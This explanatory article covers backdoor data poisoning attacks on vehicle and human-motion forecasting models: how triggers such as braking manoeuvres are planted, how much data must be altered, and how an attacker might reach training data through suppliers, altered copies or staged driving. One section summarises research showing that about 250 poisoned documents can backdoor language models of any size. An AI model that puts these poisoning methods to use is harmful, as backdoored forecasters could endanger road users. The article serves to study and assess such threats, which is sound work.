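# Data poisoning attacks on trajectory and motion forecasting models

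## How motion forecasting works and what a backdoor is

Motion forecasting, also known as trajectory prediction, means predicting where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from how they have just moved. Self-driving vehicles and mobile robots do this with neural networks trained on large collections of recorded movement. In data poisoning, an attacker alters this training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. One form of poisoning implants a backdoor, which leaves the model forecasting normally until a particular input pattern, called the trigger, appears. The model then outputs a forecast that the attacker chose in advance.

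For a forecasting model, the trigger is usually a movement. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three vehicles. A self-driving car (the ego vehicle) is forecasting the path of a second car (the target vehicle), which is driving straight ahead. The attacker, in a third car (the trigger vehicle), brakes. This causes the ego vehicle to forecast that the target vehicle will change lanes instead of continuing straight, so the ego vehicle plans around a lane change that is not going to happen.

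### Between perception and planning

The software of a self-driving vehicle often runs in stages. In the perception stage, detectors and trackers turn the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, each with a position followed over time. The forecaster uses these tracks to estimate where each object will go. A planner then picks a path for the self-driving vehicle that keeps clear of the forecast paths, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. A bad forecast can cause harm only through its effect on the planner, so evidence that an attacker can corrupt a forecast does not by itself show that the car will crash.

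The forecaster usually receives no camera images. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) assumes a detailed map and a detection and tracking system good enough for self-driving, and builds its forecaster on top of them. Entrants in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, a public contest, likewise get tracks and a map but no sensor data. Anything an attacker feeds such a model therefore has to reach it as a sequence of positions.

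Robots that work near people also need motion forecasts. *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) lists delivery robots and robots that move through crowds among the uses of pedestrian forecasting. A robot arm that shares a bench with a worker needs a finer forecast that includes where the worker's hand and elbow will be, so the forecast covers the joints of one body instead of the positions of many agents.

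### The task

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, write the past and the future of vehicle $i$, viewed from above, as two lists of coordinates:

$$X_i = \{(x_i, y_i)^{t-O+1}, \dots, (x_i, y_i)^{t}\}, \qquad Y_i = \{(x_i, y_i)^{t+1}, \dots, (x_i, y_i)^{t+T}\}$$

Here $t$ is the present, $O$ is the number of observed time steps and $T$ is the number of steps to forecast. The map $\ell$ is a long list of points along the lanes. A forecaster is a function that takes the pasts of all $n$ agents and the map, $(X_1, \dots, X_n, \ell)$, and returns one or more candidates for $Y_i$. Training adjusts the function until its output is close to the recorded $Y_i$.

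The later part of each recording serves as the correct answer for the earlier part, so nobody has to label the data by hand. An attacker who edits the later seconds changes what the model learns to predict, while editing the earlier seconds changes the situation in which it makes that prediction.

The same past can lead to more than one future. For example, cars approaching a junction may all slow down, then half turn right while the other half go straight on. A model that can output only one path, and is trained to minimise squared distance, does best by forecasting the average of the two, which cuts across the corner where nobody drives. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this failure in single-path models. Most current forecasters therefore output several paths with a probability for each, but during training these paths can collapse into near-copies of one another. To avoid this, one family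 of models corrects only the output path that best matches the recorded future in each training sample. CoverNet instead treats forecasting as a choice from a prepared set of paths. In one version, fewer than 2,000 paths were enough to come within about two metres of the six-second trajectories in a large sample.

One car's past can affect the forecast for another because the network mixes information between agents, nowadays mostly by a mechanism called attention. The network turns each agent's track into vectors of numbers. For agent $i$ it compares a "query" vector $q_i$ with a "key" vector $k_j$ from every agent $j$, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the agents' "value" vectors $v_j$ with those weights:

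$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The forecast for agent $i$ comes out of $z_i$. Autobot, the forecaster that Messaoud and colleagues attacked, alternates between attention over time steps and attention over agents. There are good reasons for the design: a driver brakes because the car in front did, and the forecast ought to reflect it. But the weights depend on what the network learned in training, and nothing in the formula confines them to vehicles that could plausibly influence the target. If the target vehicles in the training data keep braking whenever a car behind them does something odd, the network can learn that too.

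### Scoring a forecast

Researchers score forecasts by their distance from the recorded path. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all forecast steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_\tau - y_\tau \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_\tau$ is the forecast position and $y_\tau$ the recorded one. Take a car that drives straight on at 10 metres per second, and a model that outputs two paths for it: path A, straight on but a little too slow, and path B, a right turn. Positions are in metres, forward first and leftward second.

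| Time | Recorded | Path A | Error of A | Path B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 m | (10, −1) | 1 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (18, 0) | 2 m | (17, −4) | 5 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (27, 0) | 3 m | (21, −12) | 15 m |

Path A has an ADE of 2 m and an FDE of 3 m. Path B has an ADE of 7 m and an FDE of 15 m.

The best-of-k versions, minADE$_k$ and minFDE$_k$, use only the smallest error among the $k$ paths to which the model gave the highest probability. If the model gave the right turn the higher probability, its minADE$_1$ is 7 m and its minADE$_2$ is 2 m. This is reasonable because the car could have turned right, and a model should not be penalized for predicting a sensible possibility that happened not to occur.

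The score ignores every path except the one closest to the truth. If path B swung left across the ego vehicle's lane instead, minADE$_2$ would still be 2 m. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Argoverse*, point out that a model with five good paths gets the same error as a model with one good path and four bad ones. They suggest also measuring the share of forecasts that stay within the drivable area, which counts every path, although a path into the wrong lane would still pass. Messaoud and colleagues note that a backdoor that disturbs only the paths that are not closest to the truth will not change ADE and FDE on ordinary data at all. They left the detailed study of this to later work. A planner has to deal with all the paths, because at the time of driving there is no recorded future to show which one is best.

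Best-of-k scoring also lowers the reported error considerably. On the nuScenes dataset, one version of CoverNet had an average error of 3.87 m when only its most probable path counted, 1.96 m with the best of five and 1.28 m with the best of fifteen. For comparison, ordinary traffic lanes in the parts of Miami that Chang and colleagues mapped are on average 3.84 m wide, though much of a forecast's error may lie along the lane, from a wrong guess at speed. An error in metres therefore means little without $k$ and the time horizon. Definitions also vary. In Argoverse, minADE is the average error of the path with the smallest *final* error, which need not be the path with the smallest average error.

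### The recordings

Two driving datasets and one dataset of human body motion matter most here. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built *nuScenes* from drives in Boston and Singapore, from which they hand-picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Expert annotators drew 3D boxes around the objects in each scene at half-second intervals. Phan-Minh and colleagues then cut these scenes into forecasting samples, each one vehicle at one moment, and dropped vehicles that stood still or left the map, which left 32,186 training samples. The usual task is to observe two seconds of motion and forecast the next six, which at two positions per second means twelve future points. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. A rate of 5% is about 1,600 samples, many of which overlap because they come from the same short scenes.

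Argoverse is larger, and nobody annotated its forecasting data by hand. Chang and colleagues took 1,006 hours of driving by a fleet of autonomous vehicles in Pittsburgh and Miami, tracked the surrounding objects with software, and searched for vehicles that were at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic. This produced 324,557 five-second sequences, of which 205,942 are for training. The model observes two seconds (20 positions) and forecasts three (30 positions). Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is too large to verify in full. It contains some tracking errors, so a track altered by an attacker would not be the only inaccurate one.

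*Efficient Motion Prediction* (2024) describes the Argoverse sequences as rather simple, with most vehicles going straight ahead, even though the sequences were selected for interesting behaviour. Messaoud and colleagues observe the same of nuScenes. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios from six cities, and models forecast six seconds of motion from five seconds of observation. Waymo's contest appears harder still, because entrants must forecast eight seconds jointly for two interacting agents from only one second of past motion.

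Human3.6M provides finer-grained data on body movement. It contains 3.6 million 3D poses of eleven professional actors, six men and five women, in 17 everyday scenarios such as smoking, taking a photo or talking on the phone. The actors performed in a studio with no robot present, while a motion capture system recorded their joint positions and angles and four cameras filmed at 50 frames per second. A forecaster trained on this data takes a short sequence of poses and predicts the next ones.

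### Three kinds of attack

An attacker can interfere with a forecaster during training or while it is running. In a run-time attack, the model was trained without tampering, and the attacker searches for a small change to the input that exploits a weakness the model already has. Saadatnejad and colleagues found such changes for pedestrian forecasters. In one of their examples, shifting the observed positions by less than 5 cm made the model forecast a collision between two people.

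Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. The cruder form makes the model perform worse on ordinary inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an attack of this kind on a network trained by many parties, in which altering 10% of the data was enough to make the network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. The paper adds that the victim would probably notice, because a routine test on held-out data would show the poor performance. A backdoor is poisoning that this test does not detect. The held-out data contain no trigger, and the model's error on inputs without a trigger (the clean error) stays close to that of an unpoisoned model.

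*BadNets* was an attack on image classifiers, and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes it as the first backdoor attack that anyone proposed. Its recipe has three steps:

1. Take some of the training images, for instance photographs of stop signs, and paste a small mark on copies of them. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.
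2. Give the marked copies the label that the attacker wants, here "speed limit".
3. Train the network on the clean and the marked images together.

The network learns ordinary signs from the clean images, and from the marked ones it learns that the sticker overrides everything else. In the experiments, the three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the network without a backdoor. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, but someone who checked only the average could easily have accepted the model. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

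With handwritten digits, the attack succeeded when marked images made up 10% of the training set. In another test, a network with a backdoor for American signs was partly retrained on clean Swedish ones. Its accuracy on Swedish signs was 75% without the sticker and 62% with it, so some of the backdoor had survived.

*BadNets* assumes a powerful attacker. The victim has outsourced the training, and the attacker may choose the training settings or even set the network's parameters by hand. Messaoud and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can alter some of the recorded driving data but leaves the training to the victim.

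## What an attacker must control

An attacker needs write access to some of the recorded movement used to train the victim's model. They must choose which part of each recording to falsify, usually without seeing the model, and falsify enough recordings for it to learn the false pattern. Once the model is running in a vehicle or robot, someone must perform the trigger where its sensors can detect it.

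Three groups of researchers have described attackers of this kind, and their assumptions differ. Messaoud and colleagues attacked a model that forecasts vehicle motion. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli did the same in *IMPOSITION* (2023), which Pourkeshavarz and colleagues later rewrote as *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, giving the attacker more power over the data. Xu, Wang and Chang attacked models that forecast human body motion in *BadHMP* (2024).

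| | Messaoud and colleagues | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, *IMPOSITION* | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, rewritten version | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the data | Can alter a fraction | Contaminates the data and passes it on | Full access | Supplies the training set |
| Changes to the past | Adds a vehicle or edits an existing one | Adds the movements of several vehicles | Edits movements and the road layout | Replaces the movement of one arm |
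| Changes to the future | Replaces the target vehicle's path | None, in the equation for the optimised attack | Yes | Replaces the movement of every joint |
| Knowledge of the victim's model | None | None, or only the architecture; uses a surrogate model | None; uses a surrogate model | None |
| Share of samples altered | 5% to 30% | 5% to 50% | 5% to 50% | 2% to 15% |
| Performing the trigger | One vehicle, or two for one of the triggers | Several vehicles | The attacker's vehicle | A person moving one arm |
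| Control of training | None | None | None | None |

In all four papers, the victim trains the model. *IMPOSITION* is unclear about the attacker's access to the data. Its summary describes the attack as working without "direct poisoning of the training data", but in its threat model the attacker contaminates the data and distributes it. The threat model fits the method, which inserts the movements of extra vehicles into training scenes.

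### Changing the past, the future or both

The obvious way to teach a model a false link is to write the trigger into the past and the target response into the future, as Messaoud and colleagues do. They add a vehicle near the target vehicle, or change the movement of an existing one, and then replace the target vehicle's future with braking or a right turn. Adding a vehicle gives the attacker exact control over where the trigger occurs, but the attacker must keep it from colliding with real vehicles. The false future need not be strictly drivable, because nobody will drive it, but it should look roughly drivable or the victim may notice it.

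Xu and colleagues copy the movement of a left arm from one recording onto the body in another. They change only that arm in the observed frames, so a person playing football still appears to be playing football. In the later frames, which the model has to forecast, they replace the movement of the whole body.

An attacker who can edit only the past can still poison the model. In the equation for the optimised version of *IMPOSITION*, the victim trains on the genuine futures, and only the movements of the extra vehicles are false. The attacker first uses a surrogate model to calculate how training towards the false forecast would change the network's parameters. The attacker then adjusts the extra vehicles' movements until training on them, with genuine futures, changes the parameters in nearly the same direction. This needs less write access than the method of Messaoud and colleagues but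 much more computation.

*BadDreamer* (2026) creates a false link from genuine futures with less effort. It attacks a driving world model, which generates the next frames of video, so the result does not carry over directly to a forecaster that works on tracks. Each training clip has four frames of past and four of future. The attacker draws an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and leaves the last four unchanged. Since the rider was never on the road, he is absent from the last four, and the model learns that such riders disappear.

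A similar method might work on a forecaster. The attacker could look for samples in which the target vehicle turns right and add the trigger to the past portion of those samples. But a car about to turn has often slowed down or moved across its lane, so the model can forecast the turn without the trigger and is less likely to learn the trigger. The attacker would also need to find enough suitable samples. According to Messaoud and colleagues, the clean data contain no examples of the braking response they used.

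An attacker who falsifies both the past and the future in a recording must also know where the model's input ends and the future it learns to predict begins. Xu and colleagues assume that their attacker knows nothing about the training pipeline, but their method changes one arm up to frame 50 and the whole body from frame 51, exactly where the victim in their experiments divides the recordings. The braking trigger of Messaoud and colleagues lasts two seconds because that is the usual length of the model's input. It is fair to assume that the attacker knows the division for a public benchmark, since the organisers recommend one. If a company divided the same recordings at other points, some of the false future would end up in the model's input. The backdoor might still work, but these experiments do not test that.

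In nuScenes, the same few seconds of a car's movement can appear in several samples, as the future in one and the past in the next. An attacker who edits only some of the finished samples leaves the car in two different places at the same moment, which a simple consistency check would find. Editing the underlying recording avoids this contradiction but also changes samples the attacker may not have wanted to alter.

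### Knowing the victim's model

Messaoud and colleagues derive their triggers from simple formulas and from patterns in the data, and Xu and colleagues take theirs from other recordings. Neither kind of trigger depends on the victim's network. An attacker who optimises a trigger, however, needs a network to optimise it against, and uses the surrogate model for this.

*IMPOSITION*, by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, tested how much it matters whether the surrogate has the same architecture as the target model. An attack counted as successful if it raised the final displacement error by more than a metre. Against the forecaster AgentFormer, the attack succeeded on 89% of poisoned test samples with a surrogate of the same architecture and on 78% with a different one. Against Trajectron++, the figures were 81% and 82%. Knowing the architecture therefore helped against AgentFormer but made almost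 no difference against Trajectron++. Two architectures are too few to say which result is typical.

The attacker also needs data to train a surrogate. The rewritten version of the paper assumes access to the full training set, although a separate experiment allows only part of it. An attacker can easily read all of a public dataset but will find it hard to get altered samples into the victim's copy. A supplier who annotates one batch of a company's private recordings can alter that batch but may never see the rest.

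### Performing the trigger

To use a backdoor in most commercial systems, an attacker needs some way to submit an input. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and almost half (48%) said that outsiders could not query their model. A self-driving car on a public road is much more exposed. Its sensors track whatever is nearby, so anyone who drives close to it can supply input to its forecaster without breaking into the vehicle's software.

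The attacker must execute the movement well enough for the model to recognise it, within the limits of what a car can safely do. This gets harder with every vehicle involved. Messaoud and colleagues tested a trigger in which two cars move in synchrony. The model learned it well, but they did not pursue it because an attacker would have to control both cars in traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) also uses a multi-vehicle trigger, which activates when the vehicles follow particular trajectories around the ego vehicle. The attack targets a driving policy, a model that outputs driving actions directly.

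The attacker normally cannot see the forecast. If the ego vehicle does not react to the trigger, its model may never have been trained on the poisoned data, or may not have learned the backdoor. The trigger may also have been slightly off, or the false forecast may not have changed the planner's output. The attacker cannot distinguish these causes from outside the vehicle and can only test the attack by trying again.

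Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh the drawbacks of an attack against its benefits, and a driver who wants to endanger the car behind can simply brake in front of it. A backdoor, by contrast, lets the trigger vehicle keep its distance and appear to drive normally, and the same movement would work on every vehicle that runs the poisoned model. These advantages matter much more to an attacker who wants to disrupt a whole fleet than to one who wants to harm a particular car.

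### From shares to numbers

This table turns poisoning rates into numbers of training samples for the two driving datasets.

| Share altered | nuScenes (32,186 samples) | Argoverse (205,942 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 644 | 4,119 |
| 5% | 1,609 | 10,297 |
| 10% | 3,219 | 20,594 |
| 30% | 9,656 | 61,783 |
| 50% | 16,093 | 102,971 |

The nuScenes training, validation and test sets together hold 49,787 forecasting samples from at most 1,000 scenes, or about 50 samples per scene. At that rate, 1,609 samples come from roughly 32 scenes of 20 seconds each, or only about eleven minutes of recorded driving. An attacker who could rewrite that many complete scenes might therefore reach 5%, if most of their samples had room for the trigger and the response.

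Five percent is the smallest share of the training data that Messaoud and colleagues and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried altering, and it worked in both cases, so a smaller share may also work. Messaoud and colleagues say they chose their range because it was customary in research on backdoors, much of which concerns images. According to Grosse and colleagues, 20 of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review tested attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other 12 tested attacks that altered less than 10%. Their survey suggests that access to 10–30% of the data is the least common situation in practice, since companies tended to draw either a large part of their training data from public sources or none of it. Grosse and Alexandre Alahi, another author of the survey, also worked on the backdoor study with Messaoud.

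#### Whether the share matters at all

The poisoned share of a training set is the right measure only if clean data dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase to each training set. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

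Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned finished models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples. They caution that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more poisoned samples. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that companies normally add.

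If 250 samples were also enough to poison a forecaster, the attacker would need only 0.8% of nuScenes or 0.12% of Argoverse. The forecasting experiments cannot confirm or rule this out. Messaoud and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *IMPOSITION* all vary the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned samples rises with the share.

There is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to every trigger. The trigger phrase in a language model can be a string that never occurs in ordinary text, whereas cars brake all the time. Suppose that a forecaster outputs a single path and minimises squared error, and that a share $p$ of the $N$ clean samples contains the trigger by chance. The attacker contributes $m$ samples in which the target response follows the trigger. The best forecast for an input with the trigger is then a weighted average of the target response and whatever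 usually happens after such a movement. The weight of the target response is

$$w = \frac{m}{m + pN}$$

If the trigger never occurs in ordinary traffic, $p$ is zero and $w$ is 1 for a dataset of any size. The attacker then needs only enough samples for the model to learn the pattern, as with the language models. Suppose instead that 0.5% of clean samples contain the trigger. In nuScenes, 250 poisoned samples and 161 clean ones would then contain it, so $w$ is 0.61. In Argoverse, the same 250 poisoned samples are mixed with about 1,030 clean ones that contain it, and $w$ falls to 0.20. To keep $w$ the same in a larger dataset, the attacker has to poison the same share of it.

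This simplified calculation does not predict actual success rates, since real forecasters output several paths and use many other cues. But it agrees with what Messaoud and colleagues saw when the trigger was only a car in a certain position. Other cars in the clean data occupied the same position without the target response, and the model could not distinguish the two cases. Their triggers worked best when based on rare patterns.

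Training on the same data repeatedly may help the attacker. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns a backdoor. Xu and colleagues trained their forecasters for 50 passes through the data, so 250 poisoned samples would have appeared 12,500 times in total. A forecaster might therefore need fewer distinct poisoned samples than a language model that sees most of its text only once. Someone could settle this by poisoning Argoverse subsets of different sizes with the same number of samples.

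### Supplying a finished model instead

Most of these difficulties disappear if the attacker can give the victim a trained model, as Gu and colleagues assumed for image classifiers. The attacker can then use as many poisoned samples as necessary, change the loss function (the error that training minimises) and check that the backdoor works before delivery. The victim receives no poisoned recordings and can inspect only the model. Xu and colleagues mention that an attacker could use their poisoned samples either to train a malicious model or to release a contaminated dataset.

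*TrojanTO* (2025) suggests that attackers can do more if they control part of the training process, though it studies a different kind of model, one that learns to control a system from recorded sequences of states and actions. When the researchers poisoned between 10% and 90% of these recordings, the backdoor did not succeed in every test environment. Larger shares made it more reliable but damaged the model's normal performance. When they instead altered the batches of data that the model received during training, which an attacker who only contributes recordings cannot do, the attack worked in all three environments.

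Downloading a trained model is common practice. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24% said they used none. Fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor; the one for American road signs partly survived it. The survey covers AI in general, and only about one in eleven respondents worked for a carmaker or automotive supplier, so it cannot show how often companies build their forecasters on shared checkpoints.

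### Ways into the training data

Companies were worried about poisoned data before anyone had tried it on forecasting models. Messaoud and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kumar and colleagues for the finding that companies considered attacks through the training data the most relevant kind. In a 2023 survey of companies' exposure by Grosse and colleagues, about 72% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 7% said that the data were public. Of the respondents with closed data, 47% used no public data, but many others had collected part of theirs from public sources, and 17% had taken more than half from such sources.

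Carlini and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Souly and colleagues, argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models. The same share would be 87 samples in the driving dataset nuScenes and 556 in Argoverse. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, while the data in nuScenes and Argoverse come from vehicles that the organisers sent out. To poison a driving dataset of this kind, an attacker would have to break into the server that hosts it or get the victim to use an altered copy.

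Altered copies seem the more likely of the two. Researchers often convert a dataset into another format or cut it into ready-made samples before training, and someone who downloads such a version may never compare it with the original. *IMPOSITION* assumes a similar situation, in which the attacker contaminates the data and distributes it, but does not show how the attacker gets anyone to use the result. A victim could defend against this route quite easily by downloading from the organisers and checking that the files are identical.

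Outside suppliers have more direct access. Xu and colleagues assume a malicious third party that provides the training set. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that the practicality of this has been studied less. An annotation supplier could poison driving data without recording any. Forecasters train on tracks made from the boxes that nuScenes annotators drew, so an annotator could turn a straight path into a lane change by moving the boxes slightly. The lidar recording would still show the car's true position, so a second annotator or an automatic tracker could expose the change. With Argoverse, the attacker would instead have to tamper with the tracking software or its output.

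The case that insiders pose a threat rests on reasoning alone. An employee who prepares training data could alter both past and future trajectories, would know exactly how the company cuts its data into samples, and could read the model's code. This attacker would meet every requirement more easily than the attackers in the forecasting papers. Many such employees could also change the training procedure or replace the finished model, and so would have little need for subtle poisoning. The figures above from Grosse and colleagues concern access by outsiders, so they do not measure this risk.

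Uploads from customers' vehicles are another theoretical route. If a carmaker trains on drives from its customers' cars, an owner could tamper with a car and send false tracks. Dilution would be a serious obstacle. If 100,000 cars contributed equally, an attacker would need 5,000 of them to supply 5% of the data. But a carmaker is unlikely to use all of it. A filter for interesting manoeuvres, like the one behind Argoverse, would keep a staged unusual manoeuvre and discard most ordinary driving, which would increase the attacker's share. Research on world models already treats updates after deployment as a point of attack. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a world model's operation into six stages, from data to feedback and update, and lists an example of an attack on the last one.

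An attacker could also stage the movements in front of a vehicle that is collecting recordings, without altering the data. Messaoud and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that attackers could record their own driving and use it as the trigger and the response. Staged data would pass any check against the raw sensor recordings, because the movements really happened. However, staging takes a lot of work. A second driver has to perform the target response, since the recorded future will show what the target vehicle actually did. Each performance fills the two observed seconds of only a few samples, even if the samples overlap, so reaching 1,609 samples could take hundreds of performances, all within range of a recording vehicle. A rare trigger that needed only a few dozen samples would make the plan much more realistic, but nobody has measured whether so few would be enough. This route is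 also based on reasoning rather than experiment.

### Reported cases

Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey that reported cases of poisoning in industry, but they do not describe the cases or say whether any involved vehicles or robots. The forecasting attacks by Messaoud and colleagues, by Xu and colleagues, and in *IMPOSITION* were laboratory work, in which the researchers altered public datasets and trained the victim models themselves.

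A real poisoning attack might be hard to recognise. Forecasting models make large errors even on ordinary traffic, so one bad forecast in a vehicle's log would give investigators little reason to suspect poisoning. They would need to see the same error follow the same movement repeatedly, or find the altered samples in the training data. A company could not look for those samples unless it had kept the exact data used to train each version of its model.

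## How these backdoors differ from backdoors in image classifiers

A backdoor in an image classifier links a mark in a picture to a wrong label, while one in a motion forecaster links a movement to a wrong prediction of someone's path over the next several seconds. This difference makes some of the attacker's work harder and some of it easier. It also leaves researchers without an obvious way to count successful attacks.

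### The trigger is a movement

When a backdoor's trigger is a movement, a real vehicle or body must be able to perform it, and it lasts only as long as someone does. Messaoud and colleagues therefore rule out triggers that no car could perform or that would endanger the attacker. By contrast, the Post-it note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign as a trigger could have carried any pattern and would have stayed there after they left.

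Their braking trigger shows what these limits mean in practice. A car that brakes evenly from speed $v_0$ to a standstill in $t' = 2$ seconds has travelled this far by time $t$:

$$s(t) = v_0\left(t - \frac{t^2}{2t'}\right)$$

A car that brakes from 10 metres per second (36 km/h) to a stop in two seconds travels 10 metres and decelerates at 5 m/s², which is hard braking but possible for any car. At 20 metres per second, it would have to decelerate at 10 m/s², about the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The attacker could therefore perform this trigger in a city but probably not on a motorway. Stopping this quickly is also risky when another car follows closely. Another trigger requires the attacker to slow down, speed up and slow down again, following a fixed sequence of speeds.

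Pourkeshavarz and colleagues keep their triggers realistic with a kinematic bicycle model, a simplified model of a car with one front and one rear wheel that can roll and steer but not slide sideways. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* defines a trigger more loosely, by the regions of road that each attacking car must reach, avoid or stay in during certain time windows. Any path that meets these conditions counts as the trigger, which makes the attack more practical because no driver can repeat a path exactly.

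For human motion data, Xu and colleagues rescale the copied arm to fit the recipient's bones. They then check the poisoned recordings for changes in bone length, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In Human3.6M, the largest acceleration was about 1% lower in the poisoned samples than in the clean ones, and the largest jerk was about 4% higher. These checks show that the edited data look natural, but not that a person could make the arm movement on cue while playing football.

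The movement also has to reach the forecaster through the detector and the tracker. It survives this better than a printed pattern, which can become unrecognisable when the viewing angle, distance or light changes. A tracker turns a braking car into much the same list of positions in sun or shade, as long as the car stays tracked. But the list may be short. At nuScenes's rate of two positions per second, two seconds of observation give at most five positions, including the present one. Five positions give four average speeds and three changes of speed, which is just enough to represent slowing, speeding up and slowing again, and any quicker movement would be lost between samples.

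Pourkeshavarz and colleagues added random noise to the test trajectories to imitate disturbances on the road. Their supplement reports that the attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.5%. However, the main paper gives 91.1% for what appears to be the same attack without noise, and 95.3% for accuracy on clean data. The supplement may therefore have swapped the two columns, in which case success fell from 91.1% to 83.4%. The attack survived the noise either way, but the noise followed the natural variation between recorded trajectories, so the test gives little evidence of whether the attack would still work if a tracker lost the trigger car behind a lorry for a second.

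When a model takes video as input, the trigger also has to look right from one frame to the next, which isn't a concern for a classifier of single photographs. In *BadDreamer*, the attacker resizes and repositions the trigger, a yellow delivery rider, in each frame to fit the motion in the scene.

### The output is a path

Gu and colleagues poisoned a classifier by giving every marked stop sign the same label. A forecasting model has no single output for braking, because the path depends on the car's starting speed. A car that brakes evenly to a stop over six seconds covers 15 metres if it starts at 5 metres per second and 30 metres if it starts at 10. An attacker who wants the model to forecast braking therefore has to write a different false path into each sample, and the model has to learn the rule that connects those paths.

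Messaoud and colleagues found that Autobot had difficulty learning to predict the false path. Even when they trained it only on samples that paired a braking trigger with a braking response, its error against that path stayed above two metres. They suggest this is because the response depends on the target vehicle's speed and path.

Xu and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty. They take the displacement of each joint from one source recording and add it to the last observed pose of the person in the poisoned sample:

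$$\tilde{X}_{j,n} = \tilde{X}_{j,N} + \left(\bar{X}^{\text{src}}_{j,n} - \bar{X}^{\text{src}}_{j,N}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the joint, $N$ is the last observed frame, $n$ is a later frame and $\bar{X}^{\text{src}}$ is the source recording, scaled to the person's body. In their main experiment, every poisoned sample uses the same source, so the response is the same displacement each time, apart from scaling for body size. The model can memorise this displacement much as a classifier memorises a label. This probably helps to explain why their models reproduce the false movement to within millimetres while Autobot misses by metres, though forecasting one second of body motion also differs from forecasting six seconds of driving.

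Because a forecast extends over time, unlike a class label, an attacker can choose when the false pattern appears in it. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that forecast several related series of measurements. The trigger encodes where in the forecast the false pattern should appear. In traffic, a comparable trigger could determine whether the model predicts that the target vehicle will brake after one second or after four.

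### Samples overlap

In an image classification dataset, the label is stored separately from the image, so an attacker can change it without altering that image or any other. In trajectory forecasting, the label is the later part of the recording that supplies the input, and in nuScenes that later part is also the input of other samples.

Suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres per second throughout a 20-second scene. The attacker adds a trigger vehicle that brakes from second 3 to second 5, and makes the first car brake steadily to a stop from second 5 to second 11. After that, the genuine recording continues. The table shows what some of the resulting samples would contain, each with two seconds of past motion and six of future motion.

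| Present moment | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | No trigger | 2 s of genuine driving, then 4 s of false braking |
| 4 s | Half of the trigger | 1 s of genuine driving, then 5 s of false braking |
| 5 s | The whole trigger | 6 s of false braking |
| 7 s | False braking, no trigger | 4 s of false braking, then 2 s of genuine driving |
| 11 s | False braking, no trigger | 6 s of genuine driving |

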